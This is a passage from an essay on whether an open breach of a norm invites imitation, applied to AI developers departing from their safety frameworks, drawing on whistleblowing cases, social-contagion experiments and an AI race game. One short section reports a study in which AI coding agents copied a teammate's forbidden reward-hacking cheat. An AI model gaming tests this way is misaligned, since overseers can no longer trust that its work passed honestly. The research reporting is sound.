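Some actors have no suitable body to ask. The Birmingham marchers could turn only to the police commissioner who had refused them a parade permit and to state courts they believed were helping to preserve segregation. An actor shouldn't have to get permission from the people whose wrongdoing it is protesting.

An AI developer, by contrast, can grant itself an exception to its own safety framework or change the text. An outside expert who reviews the developer's risk report can't fill the FAA's role if the developer is free to release the model regardless of the expert's conclusions. A national regulator that could refuse exceptions would still have limited reach. The FAA can't make other countries accept its exemptions, and it warns applicants in its rules that a foreign government may refuse to let them operate. An airline has to land in a country to do much harm there, but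 people can use an AI model in dozens of countries on the day it is released.

Asking for permission also takes time. A pilot with an engine on fire can't file a petition and wait 120 days, so American flight rules let pilots deviate as far as an in-flight emergency requires. The FAA can then demand a written report. A developer that wants to match a rival's release rarely faces such an emergency, though the release may feel urgent because the developer would lose sales by waiting.

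### Breaking the law openly and answering for it afterwards

In 2003, the legal scholar Oren Gross proposed that officials should sometimes break the law when their government faces a grave threat, and let the public judge them afterwards. One traditional answer to such emergencies is to apply the ordinary law unchanged. Another is to bend the law, adding special powers and exceptions so that whatever the government needs to do is legal. Gross thought that neither was always adequate, and that bending the law could damage it.

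Under his model, an official who believes that breaking the law is necessary to protect the public may do so, but must openly admit it. The public then decides, directly or through its elected representatives, whether to approve the act. If it rejects her justification, she may have to answer in court, lose her position or compensate the people she harmed. She has to act before she knows what the public will decide, and Gross expected that uncertainty to make officials slower to break the law.

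The pilot and Gross's official both act first and explain later, but the flight rules already allow the pilot's exception. Gross wants the official's act to be illegal when she commits it, so that she can't claim a power that the next official will inherit. Justice Jackson had a similar aim in Korematsu, where he wanted the Supreme Court to withhold its approval from the army's order.

Sidgwick had described something close to this in his discussion of rebellion. People commonly think that rebellion is sometimes morally necessary, but also that governments should always resist it and severely punish at least the leaders if it fails. Otherwise, he wrote, people would rebel without sufficient justification. It may therefore be best for one person to do an act and for others to condemn it. The rebel sets a public example, but the punishment is also public, and anyone who copies the rebel has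 to be willing to risk it.

Gross's version is more lenient because the public may approve, and each approval makes the next breach less risky. Suppose an official would lose 50 units if the public rejected her act, and breaking the law is worth 20 units to her. If she expects a 60% chance of rejection, her expected loss is 30 and she obeys. If the public has approved several earlier breaches and she now expects a 20% chance, her expected loss is 10 and she breaks the law, because those approvals have removed most of the uncertainty that was supposed to restrain her.

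A frightened public may also approve too easily. The Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans in 1944, and voters would probably not have been stricter in the months after Pearl Harbor. The people with the most reason to object were a small minority, and many of them were in camps. An official who overrates her own judgement will probably also overrate her chance of approval, so uncertainty about approval will restrain her less than a more modest colleague.

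A company that copied this approach would have no legislature to vote on whether it was right to release an AI model early, and the customers who might judge it in practice could be the people who gained from the release. Later judgement also can't undo some kinds of harm. A government can free people from internment and compensate them, even if this is late and inadequate. But if a developer released its model's weights for anyone to download, it couldn't get the copies back after the public had rejected its reasons.

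## Whistleblowing and the fear that every employee will decide alone

A government can't take back a secret once an employee has published it, just as a developer can't take back a model's weights once they are released. In June 2013 newspapers began to print documents secretly copied by Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. President Barack Obama announced reforms the following January (*President Obama Speaks on U.S. Intelligence Programs*, White House, 2014). He also warned that if "any individual who objects to government policy" could disclose classified information, the government would be unable to keep people safe or conduct foreign policy, the Lincoln Daily News reported.

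Obama's warning can be read as a test of the leaker's principle or as a forecast of what other employees will do. As a test, it doesn't count against most leakers, because few of them claim that objecting to a policy is enough to justify a leak. Snowden's principle was that the public should know about a surveillance programme that affected its rights, and far fewer employees could use that excuse than could say they object to a policy.

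Anyone who treats Obama's worry as a forecast has to explain why leaks of this kind were so rare. About five million Americans held security clearances in 2013. In *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*, Yochai Benkler (2014) counted sixteen national security leak and whistleblowing cases in the previous decade, or fewer than two a year. He left out the everyday leaks that officials use to promote a policy or undermine a rival. The legal scholar David Pozen writes in *The Leaky Leviathan* that such leaks are constant and that the government almost never enforces the laws against them. Secrecy has therefore survived many breaches. Obama's worry makes more sense if it is about employees who defy their superiors, and if a handful of them could do great damage.

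### Why a copied leak can be worse than a copied march

The philosopher Eric Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, thinks leaking differs from civil disobedience because it overrules the government immediately. People who block a road to protest against a law leave the law in place, and the legislature can ignore them. A leaker who reveals what elected officials decided to keep secret undoes their decision without waiting for anyone to agree.

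A single careless imitator can also release a very large number of documents. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 750,000 documents to the website WikiLeaks in 2010. Checking each one for a minute, eight hours a day, would have taken her more than six working years.

Leakers can often stay anonymous. The FBI official who helped the Washington Post investigate the Watergate scandal hid his identity for over 30 years. An imitator who expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear punishment, and the public can't ask about his motives.

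Finally, outsiders can't check a leaker's judgement in advance, because they haven't seen the documents. After the leak they can judge the wrongdoing, but the evidence of any damage may still be secret. A junior analyst who reads about a disturbing operation may also not know which agents would be in danger if it became public. The philosopher David Estlund argues, in Boot's summary, that an employee should usually defer to an official process designed to get such questions right.

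But officials' judgement is just as hard to check. Without Snowden's leak, the public would have had only their word for what the phone records programme achieved. The heads of the intelligence agencies said that it had helped to foil 54 terrorist plots, but a Senate inquiry after the leak found that it had been responsible for at most one case, in which a man sent $8,500 to a Somali militant group.

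### Tests for a justified leak

The best-known answers to this worry try to separate good leaks from bad ones, as Rawls's conditions do for protest. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1980) discusses whistleblowers in general, meaning people who sound an alarm from inside their own organisation about a threat to the public. In her account, a whistleblower dissents, breaks faith with colleagues and accuses someone, and each of these brings its own duty. As a dissenter, the whistleblower should make sure the facts are right and the danger is serious and near. As a colleague, they should try internal channels first, unless there is no time or the people in charge are part of the problem. As an accuser, they should be fair to the accused and, if possible, sign the accusation.

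*Secrets and Leaks*, by the political theorist Rahul Sagar, applies stricter tests to state secrets. According to the journalist Jack Shafer's *Live and Let Leak* (2014), Sagar would keep leaking illegal because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. But Sagar thinks an official may be morally justified in breaking the law if the leak reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on "clear and convincing evidence", poses no disproportionate threat to public safety, is as limited as possible and is made publicly.

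The last condition reflects Sagar's worry about anonymous leaks. In the abstract of his chapter *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?*, he argues that officials must identify themselves so that others can assess whether their view of the wrongdoing is disinterested. When they don't, rival factions can leak against one another, and the public can't tell whom to believe. Sagar makes an exception for gross wrongdoing. His example, according to the New Statesman (2013), was the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq.

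Requiring whistleblowers to give their names deters people with something to hide, but also honest people who fear losing their jobs. Sagar recognises that fear of retaliation usually keeps officials from coming forward under their own names. A government that punishes known leakers more harshly may therefore get fewer leaks, but a larger share of them will be anonymous and hard to judge.

Candice Delmas's *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015) is more permissive about both anonymity and subject matter. She calls leaking state secrets "political vigilantism" because the leaker crosses a boundary that a democratic state has drawn around its own power. She thinks leaking can be justified if the state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that citizens ought to debate even if it is legal. The leaker should normally try lawful routes first, unless they would be useless, and must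 take care to limit the harm. She doesn't require whistleblowers to give their names, because they face heavy retaliation.

Delmas claims that the risk from deluded whistleblowers is "next to null" if they properly meet her conditions on lawful routes and harm. That may be true, but a deluded whistleblower is likely to misjudge whether he has met them. Her better evidence is that past leakers mostly exposed things that nearly everyone agrees the public should have known, although this evidence comes from the leaks that people remember and discuss.

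Boot and Benkler both propose a defence that a leaker could raise at a criminal trial, so leaking would remain a crime and a court would decide whether to excuse it. Boot, in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, argues that the defence can't rest on any individual right to leak. Under his version, the leaker must have believed that disclosure would do the public more good than harm, and a reasonable person must have been able to believe it too. A leaker who meets this test but skipped internal channels, or didn't do enough to limit the harm, would probably get a shorter sentence instead of an acquittal. Boot accepts that courts will sometimes excuse people who should have kept quiet, because he thinks it would be worse to frighten honest employees into silence.

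Under Benkler's public accountability defence, the leaker must show that they reasonably believed the disclosure exposed substantial lawbreaking or a systemic failure, took reasonable steps to limit harm, and used a channel likely to reach the public. The government can then defeat the defence only with clear and convincing evidence of specific, imminent and substantial harm that outweighs the benefit. Such harm would include exposing a named informant but not embarrassing the state. Benkler puts this burden on the government partly because it knows more about the harm and partly because officials have exaggerated such harm before.

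The five accounts would let through different leaks:

| | Would let through | Would keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Bok | A signed, accurate warning of a serious and present danger, after internal attempts | Rumours, and anonymous attacks on a colleague |
| Sagar | A signed and limited leak that proves an abuse of power; an anonymous one only for gross wrongdoing | Anonymous leaks about a disputed policy |
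| Delmas | Signed or anonymous leaks about serious wrongdoing, or about a legal policy that citizens should debate | The leak by Bush administration officials that exposed Valerie Plame as a CIA officer |
| Boot | A leak that a reasonable person could think does more good than harm, even if it turns out not to | Secrets that an employee reveals to impress friends, even if they turn out to be useful |
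| Benkler | Leaks about systemic failures, including bulk leaks through an outlet able to edit them | Satellite photos of a Soviet ship that Samuel Morison sent to a magazine; information that Lawrence Franklin gave to a pro-Israel lobby group |

A legal defence could itself encourage imitation, since the next leaker would learn from every acquittal what a court will accept. Benkler concedes that his proposal would probably lower the threshold for leaking, "but only to a degree". He reasons that the leaker would still risk prison if the defence failed, but the court would decide only after the secret was out.

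A newspaper can provide an earlier check. Experienced reporters can test whether leaked documents are genuine, remove names and refuse to publish what would only do harm, so the leaker no longer decides alone. Boot and Benkler both encourage this route, though Benkler admits that it favours established media. A leaker could still post everything online, but he would then find it much harder to claim that he had tried to limit the harm.

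### From the NSA's earlier critics to Snowden

Several people had tried to raise concerns about the NSA before Snowden did. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained about domestic surveillance to his superiors, to the inspectors general of the agency and the Defense Department, and to the intelligence committees of Congress. His complaints did not stop the surveillance. He later gave a reporter documents that Delmas describes as unclassified. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, a 1917 law written mainly for spies. They dropped those charges just before the trial, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The FBI harassed other NSA critics who had used official channels.

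Manning was also rebuffed when she raised a concern internally. She found that the Iraqi police had detained 15 people over leaflets that turned out to describe government corruption. When she reported this, her superior told her to "drop it". She tried to contact The New York Times without success and then turned to WikiLeaks. A military court sentenced her to 35 years in prison in August 2013, after Snowden had fled abroad.

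Snowden told Al Jazeera that there couldn't have been an Edward Snowden without a Thomas Drake. He told The Guardian in June 2013 that he admired Manning, but that unlike her he had examined each document to make sure that releasing it served the public. He gave his documents to selected journalists and let them decide what to print.

Snowden said that he had raised concerns with colleagues and supervisors, but the NSA said it could find only one email from him, asking a question about legal authority. The White House maintained that he had other options, though the main whistleblower laws didn't protect intelligence contractors. Delmas thinks that, after what had happened to Drake, Snowden had good reason to expect arrest before he could warn anyone.

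If Snowden's account is accurate, he learned from Drake that internal complaints were dangerous and probably useless, and he seems to have learned from Manning to be more selective. His leak would then be a more careful copy of hers, whereas the imitation objection requires imitators to be less careful. But this is Snowden's own favourable description of himself. Steven Aftergood (2014), in a review with the same title as Sagar's book, *Secrets and Leaks*, found that Snowden had met most of Sagar's conditions, but that people disputed whether he had kept the leak as small as possible. The published documents went well beyond the bulk collection of phone records. Aftergood was more troubled that Snowden wouldn't stand trial, since accepting a penalty is a common test of sincerity.

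Others leaked after Snowden. Terry Albury, an FBI agent, gave documents about the bureau's surveillance powers to the press. In 2017, Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, leaked a report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. She told the FBI agents who questioned her that she wasn't trying to be "a Snowden". Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, leaked documents about drone strikes. Prosecutors said that Hale began talking to a reporter in April 2013, two months before Snowden's leaks became public, but printed documents for him in 2014. Hale may have intended to leak them all along, or Snowden's example may have persuaded him.

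These people weren't following a leaker who had escaped lightly. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers*, only one person in the twentieth century was convicted under the Espionage Act for giving information to the press. Since 2001, governments of both parties have used the act aggressively against journalists' sources, and a judge sentenced Hale to 45 months in prison. *Implications of Our Post-Subpoena World* (2018) notes that Albury couldn't argue in court that his leak had served the public. Harsh punishment didn't stop every leak, but it may have stopped many that nobody knows about.

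Benkler found no robust evidence that leaks in general had increased, but leaks that claimed to expose systemic abuse had, as they did during the Vietnam War. He thinks a crisis of legitimacy best explains twelve to fourteen of his sixteen cases, because some insiders couldn't accept the torture, secret prisons and warrantless surveillance they saw. If so, the leaks may have come close together without the leakers copying one another.

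The leakers' statements can't establish how much earlier examples influenced them. Winner had an obvious reason to play down comparisons with Snowden when the FBI was questioning her, and Snowden had reason to present himself as following Drake's example. *Strategy for public interest leaking* notes that few leaks are well documented, because most leakers stay anonymous and never tell their stories. Employees who considered leaking but were put off by Snowden's exile have rarely told theirs either.

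In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, heard a young draft resister, Randy Kehler, say calmly that he expected to go to prison. Ellsberg later said that without Kehler's example he wouldn't have copied the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that he gave to The New York Times. Kehler's open breach of the draft law therefore helped lead Ellsberg to break a different law in secret. This is the kind of spillover that Lim describes, though few people now think that Ellsberg's reasons were worse than Kehler's.

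If failed complaints push people towards leaking, better official channels would do more to prevent it than another warning about imitation. Obama's NSA reforms did little to improve those channels. Mary Jane Wilmoth (2014), in *National security whistleblowers left out of NSA reforms*, criticised the omission of whistleblowers on the day he announced the reforms. Even modest later proposals to narrow the Espionage Act made no progress in Congress, according to *The Public Interest Defense*.

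### Reporting rights at AI companies

Employees of AI developers face a similar choice when they think their company is hiding a danger. The democratic argument against leaking is weaker here, because voters didn't choose the company's managers. But some of what employees know would be dangerous to publish. A test report that shows a company has broken its safety framework might also describe how to get past a model's filters.

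In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using such agreements to suppress criticism about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

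The signatories set their own last-resort condition, accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public. A company could therefore reduce the number of justified leaks by building a process that its staff trusted.

California's SB 53 made part of this compulsory in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models may not silence or punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly.

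These protections are narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem by chance may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. They apply to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people inside the company, but not to a newspaper. Since a developer may lawfully revise its framework, an employee who merely thinks the new version is too weak may have no violation to report.

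Reporting to investigators instead of the public limits the harm from imitation. If one employee's report encourages ten colleagues to send in mistaken ones, investigators lose some time, but nobody outside learns how to get past a filter. The colleagues also don't have to decide alone what the public should know. However, the public may learn nothing, even when the first employee was right.

Companies can offer more than the law requires. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, staff can report possible breaches anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the choices must include a board member if the report is about the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person who made the report from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises to share unredacted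 risk reports with at least 200 employees, which gives many people a chance to notice if the public version is misleading.

The company still controls what happens after a report. If it confirms one that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly but only "may" tell the public. Anthropic also says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. That leaves them free to criticise the company but doesn't permit them to publish its confidential documents.

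## Whether seeing a rule broken, or hearing the excuse, makes others break it

We can't know whether Albury, Winner and Hale would have leaked if Snowden hadn't done so in 2013, but experimenters can test the effect of an example on a small scale. They show a breach to some people and not others, then compare how many in each group break a rule. The difference corresponds to *a* − *b* in the earlier formula, the part of the later misconduct that the example caused. The breaches are minor, though, and the subjects are cyclists, students and online volunteers, not companies.

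### Graffiti, litter and a gap in a fence

*The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) reported six field experiments on people who didn't know they were being watched. In one, cyclists returned to an alley in Groningen, the Netherlands, to find a flyer strapped to their handlebars. There was no bin, and a sign on the wall prohibited graffiti. When the walls were clean, 33% of 77 cyclists dropped the flyer or hung it on someone else's bicycle, compared with 69% of another 77 when graffiti covered the walls.

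A second experiment used two police rules at a car park. The researchers put a temporary fence across the main entrance, leaving a gap of about 50 centimetres. One sign prohibited locking bicycles to the fence, and another prohibited entering there and directed people to an entrance 200 metres away. When four bicycles stood unlocked a metre from the fence, 27% of people stepped through the gap, compared with 82% when the bicycles were locked to the fence. The two groups had 44 and 49 subjects.

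In both cases people broke a different rule from the one they had seen broken, which Lim would call spillover, not mimicry. Keizer and colleagues attribute this to competing goals. People want to behave properly, but they also want comfort and gain, and seeing others ignore a rule weakens their desire to behave properly. If AI developers reacted the same way, releasing a model without filters might make rivals less careful about something else, such as protecting their models from theft.

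The effect seems to be real. Other researchers have replicated it in several European countries, and the University of Groningen was still distributing the paper in July 2026 with no retraction notice. But its size is a poor guide to how people treat more serious rules, because people lose nothing by dropping a flyer and the Groningen police generally tolerate littering. Keizer and colleagues note that the US National Research Council had found no strong support for the "broken windows" theory, which holds that visible disorder in a neighbourhood leads to more disorder and petty crime.

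### Learning how many others lie

A cyclist who sees graffiti might conclude that nobody enforces the rules. To rule out that explanation, Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, had 466 people throw a die in private and report the result for money. A report of one to five paid that many Swiss francs and a six paid nothing, so honest reports would average 2.5 francs. Nobody could find out what a particular person had thrown. Between two throws, some people learned what others had reported, which made it obvious that many had lied.

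Relative to their first claims, people who had this information then claimed about half a franc more than the control group. The effect was almost the same whether the information was about their own group of around 15 or about several hundred strangers in an earlier study. But the team's slides on the experiment, *„The Preventive Effect of Ignorance“ on the Compliance with Social Norms*, show that only about half of the gap came from informed people claiming more. Their average claim rose by about 0.25 francs, while the control group's fell by 0.23. Neither change is statistically significant on its own.

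A follow-up, Rauhut's (2013) *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, weakened the finding further. Rauhut had 240 people throw the die twelve times in each of four paid rounds. Information about other people's reports raised the average claim by 0.10 to 0.14 francs, which was not significant. He also mentions other laboratory and online experiments with similarly weak results. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* used a different kind of lying game. In it, 108 participants who saw lies in half of the trials became more suspicious than earlier participants, who had seen lies in about a quarter, but they did not lie significantly more often.

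Rauhut thinks people reacted in two opposite ways, which the average doesn't show. He had asked them to guess how much the others were claiming. He estimates that among those who guessed too low, 26% lied with the information and 13% without it, while among those who guessed too high, 22% lied with it and 56% without it. These figures probably overstate how much the information affected lying. Rauhut sorted subjects by their guesses in each round, after the information had begun to improve those guesses, so the informed and uninformed groups may have contained different kinds of people.

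The effect of an open breach plausibly depends on what other companies already believe. A company that thinks all its rivals keep their safety promises may relax its own precautions when it learns that one has not. A company that already assumes everyone cheats could learn that the breach was smaller than it had imagined. If the rival states exactly which protection is missing and which ones remain, that might even make the cynical company less likely to relax its own precautions, while a vague admission would make it more likely to.

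### Whether bad conduct spreads more easily than good

In *Contagion of Pro- and Anti-Social Behavior among Peers* (2020), the economist Eugen Dimant tested the effects of good and bad examples in the same experiment. Each participant started with €15, and so did a charity. Participants could give money to the charity, take money from it, or do neither. Most of them then saw what one other person had done and could change their decision. That person had always either given away the full €15 or taken all of the charity's money.

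Taking spread more than giving did. Takers had the most influence on people who had already behaved selfishly. Before the game everyone had answered 25 questions from a dating website, and some participants learned how many of their answers matched the other person's. A close match made both givers and takers more influential, but it had a larger effect for takers. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues likewise found that closeness between peers was crucial in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*.

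If this applies to AI developers, Amodei's race to the top will be harder to start than a race to the bottom. The earlier arithmetic suggested that a careful developer should worry most about hesitant companies, because a reckless one would probably go ahead anyway. But in Dimant's experiment, the people already inclined to behave badly changed their behavior the most, so a company somewhere between hesitant and reckless may be the most likely to copy.

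There are two reasons to be careful about applying Dimant's result to safety norms. Taking the money broke no rule, since the instructions allowed it. Also, selfish people aren't necessarily careless. A company can mean well and still badly misjudge the risks of its model, and Dimant didn't measure judgement.

### What a stated reason adds

None of the rule-breakers discussed so far, including the graffiti artist and the liars, gave reasons for what they did. *Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on stated reasons. It studies when people will take a public stand that their friends may hold against them.

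Their first participants were American liberals, who all read a Washington Post article in which a Princeton criminologist argued that putting more police officers on the street reduces violent crime. They could then join a campaign against defunding the police, a stand that can make a liberal look racially prejudiced. Those who joined could also post a tweet supporting the campaign. One version of the tweet implied that the person had read the article before joining, and the other that they had read it afterwards. Both versions were true, because the researchers had shown everyone the article twice.

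Every participant had seen the same argument, and both tweets linked to it, so the tweets differed only in whether the article could serve as an excuse. People were 11 percentage points more likely to post when it could. Bursztyn and colleagues ran the experiment twice, a year apart. When they repeated it with less stigmatized causes, the order of events made no difference, as would be expected if people were using the article to protect their reputations.

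They then tested whether the excuse worked. Other participants saw one of the tweets and could deny its author a $1 bonus. 47% denied it when the tweet had no excuse, and the share was 7 points lower when it had one. Participants who saw the excuse were also more likely to guess that the author had approved a donation to a pro-Black organisation. The share who guessed this was 27% without the excuse and 7 points higher with it.

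A parallel experiment asked conservatives to support the immediate deportation of all illegal immigrants from Mexico. The excuse was a clip of the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson claiming that illegal immigrants commit far more violent crime than citizens. The clip raised posting by 17 points, from 47%, and lowered the share of observers who denied the bonus by 7 points, from 80%. Carlson is a much less scholarly source than a criminologist, but his argument reduced the punishment by the same amount. The samples and subjects differ too much for a direct comparison, but a reason doesn't seem to have to be especially good to serve as an excuse. Bursztyn and colleagues also cite laboratory studies in which people use flimsy excuses to justify selfish behaviour.

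Their explanation fits in two short equations. A person speaks up if the benefit *B* is greater than the social cost *S*:

*B* = β × (what the person thinks the policy is worth to society + the person's own taste for it)

*S* = γ × (how strong the audience thinks that taste is, compared with the average person's)

Here β and γ are the weights the person gives to self-expression and to disapproval. An argument can raise *B* by persuading people, but it can also lower *S* without persuading anyone. Suppose a liberal's benefit from posting the tweet is 5. If her friends would take it as a sign of prejudice, and their disapproval counts for 7, she keeps quiet. If they think the article may have convinced her, their disapproval might count for only 4, and she posts although her opinion hasn't changed. As moderate people like her begin to post, the tweet becomes weaker evidence of prejudice, so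 the next person faces less disapproval too.

The same could happen with carelessness in place of prejudice. A company may want to release a model without adequate filters but expect customers and journalists to conclude that it doesn't care about safety. If a respected developer then publishes its reasons for doing the same thing, the company can say those reasons persuaded it, whether or not they did. Each further release makes the next one look less careless. The developer's reputation may matter too. Bursztyn and colleagues expect endorsements by prominent figures to provide more cover, partly because other people can plausibly say they came across the argument without looking for it.

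Excuses also have limits that a careful developer could use. They work only if observers believe that the reason really changed someone's mind. An argument that only intolerant people would go looking for may backfire on anyone who cites it, and observers might be just as sceptical of a company that stands to earn a great deal from the release. If the first developer states conditions that outsiders can check, a company that plainly fails them will find the excuse much less useful. The tweet protected its author only when the reading seemed to come before the decision, so a dated record of why a company departed from its framework could show that the company found its reason afterwards.

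Applying these findings to safety norms means extrapolating from tweets. Posting an unpopular opinion breaks no safety norm and endangers nobody, and a company must consider its lawyers, investors and regulators as well as its followers. More importantly, the reasons came from a newspaper and a television programme. No participant watched another person break a rule, heard that person's defence and then decided whether to do the same. *Justifying Dissent* is good evidence that an available excuse makes people bolder, but it doesn't show that an open deviation leads to more copying than a silent one.

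### A race between two imaginary companies

Competition can spread a breach even when no one offers an argument for it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers and asked each to act for a company in a technological race.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

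Unsafe choices put only the winner at risk of a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who played Unsafe in a third of the rounds under the 60% maximum would face a 20% risk.

The table works out what a player would expect to earn from a nine-round race by making the same choice every time.

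| | Against a rival who always plays Safe | Against a rival who always plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival's choice. A player in those groups could sincerely prefer a safe race and still switch to Unsafe after seeing the rival do so. The developer in the running example makes much the same claim when it says that holding back alone would protect nobody.

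Fernández Domingos and Han found that the 241 participants in their 60% and 90% risk groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels, although they had predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90%. In a 10% group of 97 people added later, the figure was 64%. (A caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the averages and the regressions agree.) They had also predicted that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices, but it did not when measured by a choice among six gambles.

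They then looked for patterns in the 2,888 choices that the 338 players made after the opening round. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had. In one of the simpler regressions, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 70%. Adding interactions between the two players' moves and their positions reduced the multiplier to about 1.9.

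The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the fullest regression, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result is barely statistically significant and disappears if the regression leaves out the player's opening move. After rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

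Even the effect of the opponent's move is less certain than it looks. Two players in a pair share a history, so one may seem to follow the other when both are reacting to something earlier. In the preplanned regression, which allows for some pairs being less safe overall than others, the multiplier falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these later findings are exploratory and don't isolate cause and effect.

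To see what such reactions might lead to, they built a model of a population in which players copy strategies that earn more. It has four strategies. Two always play Safe or always play Unsafe. The others copy the opponent's previous move, but one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When a player with strategy B compares notes with a player using A, the chance of switching to A is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

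where *f* is what each strategy earns and β (a different quantity from the one in the dissent model) is how strongly players respond to the difference. Occasionally a player also tries a strategy at random.

When β is 2, players almost always switch to a strategy that earns 20 units more. At this setting, always playing Unsafe does best if the maximum risk is 10%. At 60%, the most successful strategy is to play Unsafe first and then copy the opponent. At 90%, it is to play Safe first and then copy. So a high enough risk to the player can favour a cautious start, but a player who starts that way will still respond to an unsafe move with an unsafe move.

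The real participants were much less consistent. The researchers had to set β at 0.01 to match them. At that value, a player switches to a strategy that earns 20 units more only 55% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers had also chosen the four strategies after seeing the data. The model shows that copying an opponent's unsafe moves can be advantageous, but its fit to the experiment is weak evidence that participants copied for this reason.

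The game leaves out two things that matter for safety norms, and they work in opposite directions. Risky play endangered only the player who chose it, whereas a dangerous AI model mostly endangers other people, so a real company may have even less reason to hold back. But the game also had no norm to break, since both choices were allowed, nobody had promised to play Safe, and no regulator or customer could punish a player who didn't. An actual promise might make companies slower to match a rival's breach.

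### Cheating among software agents

AI systems sometimes copy each other's rule-breaking too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a version without such labels, 54 of 84 agents copied a cheat when nobody commented on it, and 53 of 84 did when the cheater recommended it in the team's chat, so the recommendation added nothing to the example. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. But these were software agents rather than companies, and most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat.

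### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows people the same breach with and without a public justification and then compares how careful and careless observers respond. Testing the imitation objection requires that comparison, and the race game could be adapted to make it.

The players would first estimate the risk in practice cases, so that the experimenter could tell good judges of risk from poor ones. They would then agree that nobody may play Unsafe unless their own risk of a setback is below 5%, which each player would estimate from imperfect information. One group would see a rival keep to the rule, a second would see the rival play Unsafe without comment, and a third would see the rival play Unsafe with the explanation that it had checked its risk and found it to be 3%.

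The main measure would be how often players whose true risk is above 5% play Unsafe anyway. Suppose 20% of the poor judges do so after seeing the rule kept, 35% after the silent breach and 50% after the explained one. Then the example and the excuse would each have added 15 points, and a careful actor would have reason to worry about publishing its justification. If the last two figures were both 35%, the explanation would hardly matter, and the actor should worry about the breach itself. If the explanation lowered the figure from 35% to 25% because it reminded people of the limit, then stating strict conditions would have some of the effect that King and Rawls hoped for. The good judges might respond quite differently, so an average over all the players could hide the effect on the poor judges.

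## What happened after open deviations in war, science and company law

Nobody can run that experiment on governments or fertility clinics. For norms of this kind the evidence has to come from history, where it is tempting to call every later breach a copy. Three tests help to check the claim:

- **Citation:** the later actor pointed to the earlier act when defending its own.
- **Cost:** the earlier act made the later one cheaper, for instance by supplying an argument, a method or a record of lenient treatment.
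- **Counterfactual:** the later act would probably not have happened otherwise.

Citation is the easiest evidence of imitation to check and the least reliable. An actor that has already decided to deviate will cite whatever helps its case, and one that is copying may prefer not to mention the example. Under the earlier definition, harm counts against an example only if it passes the counterfactual test.

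### NATO's war over Kosovo

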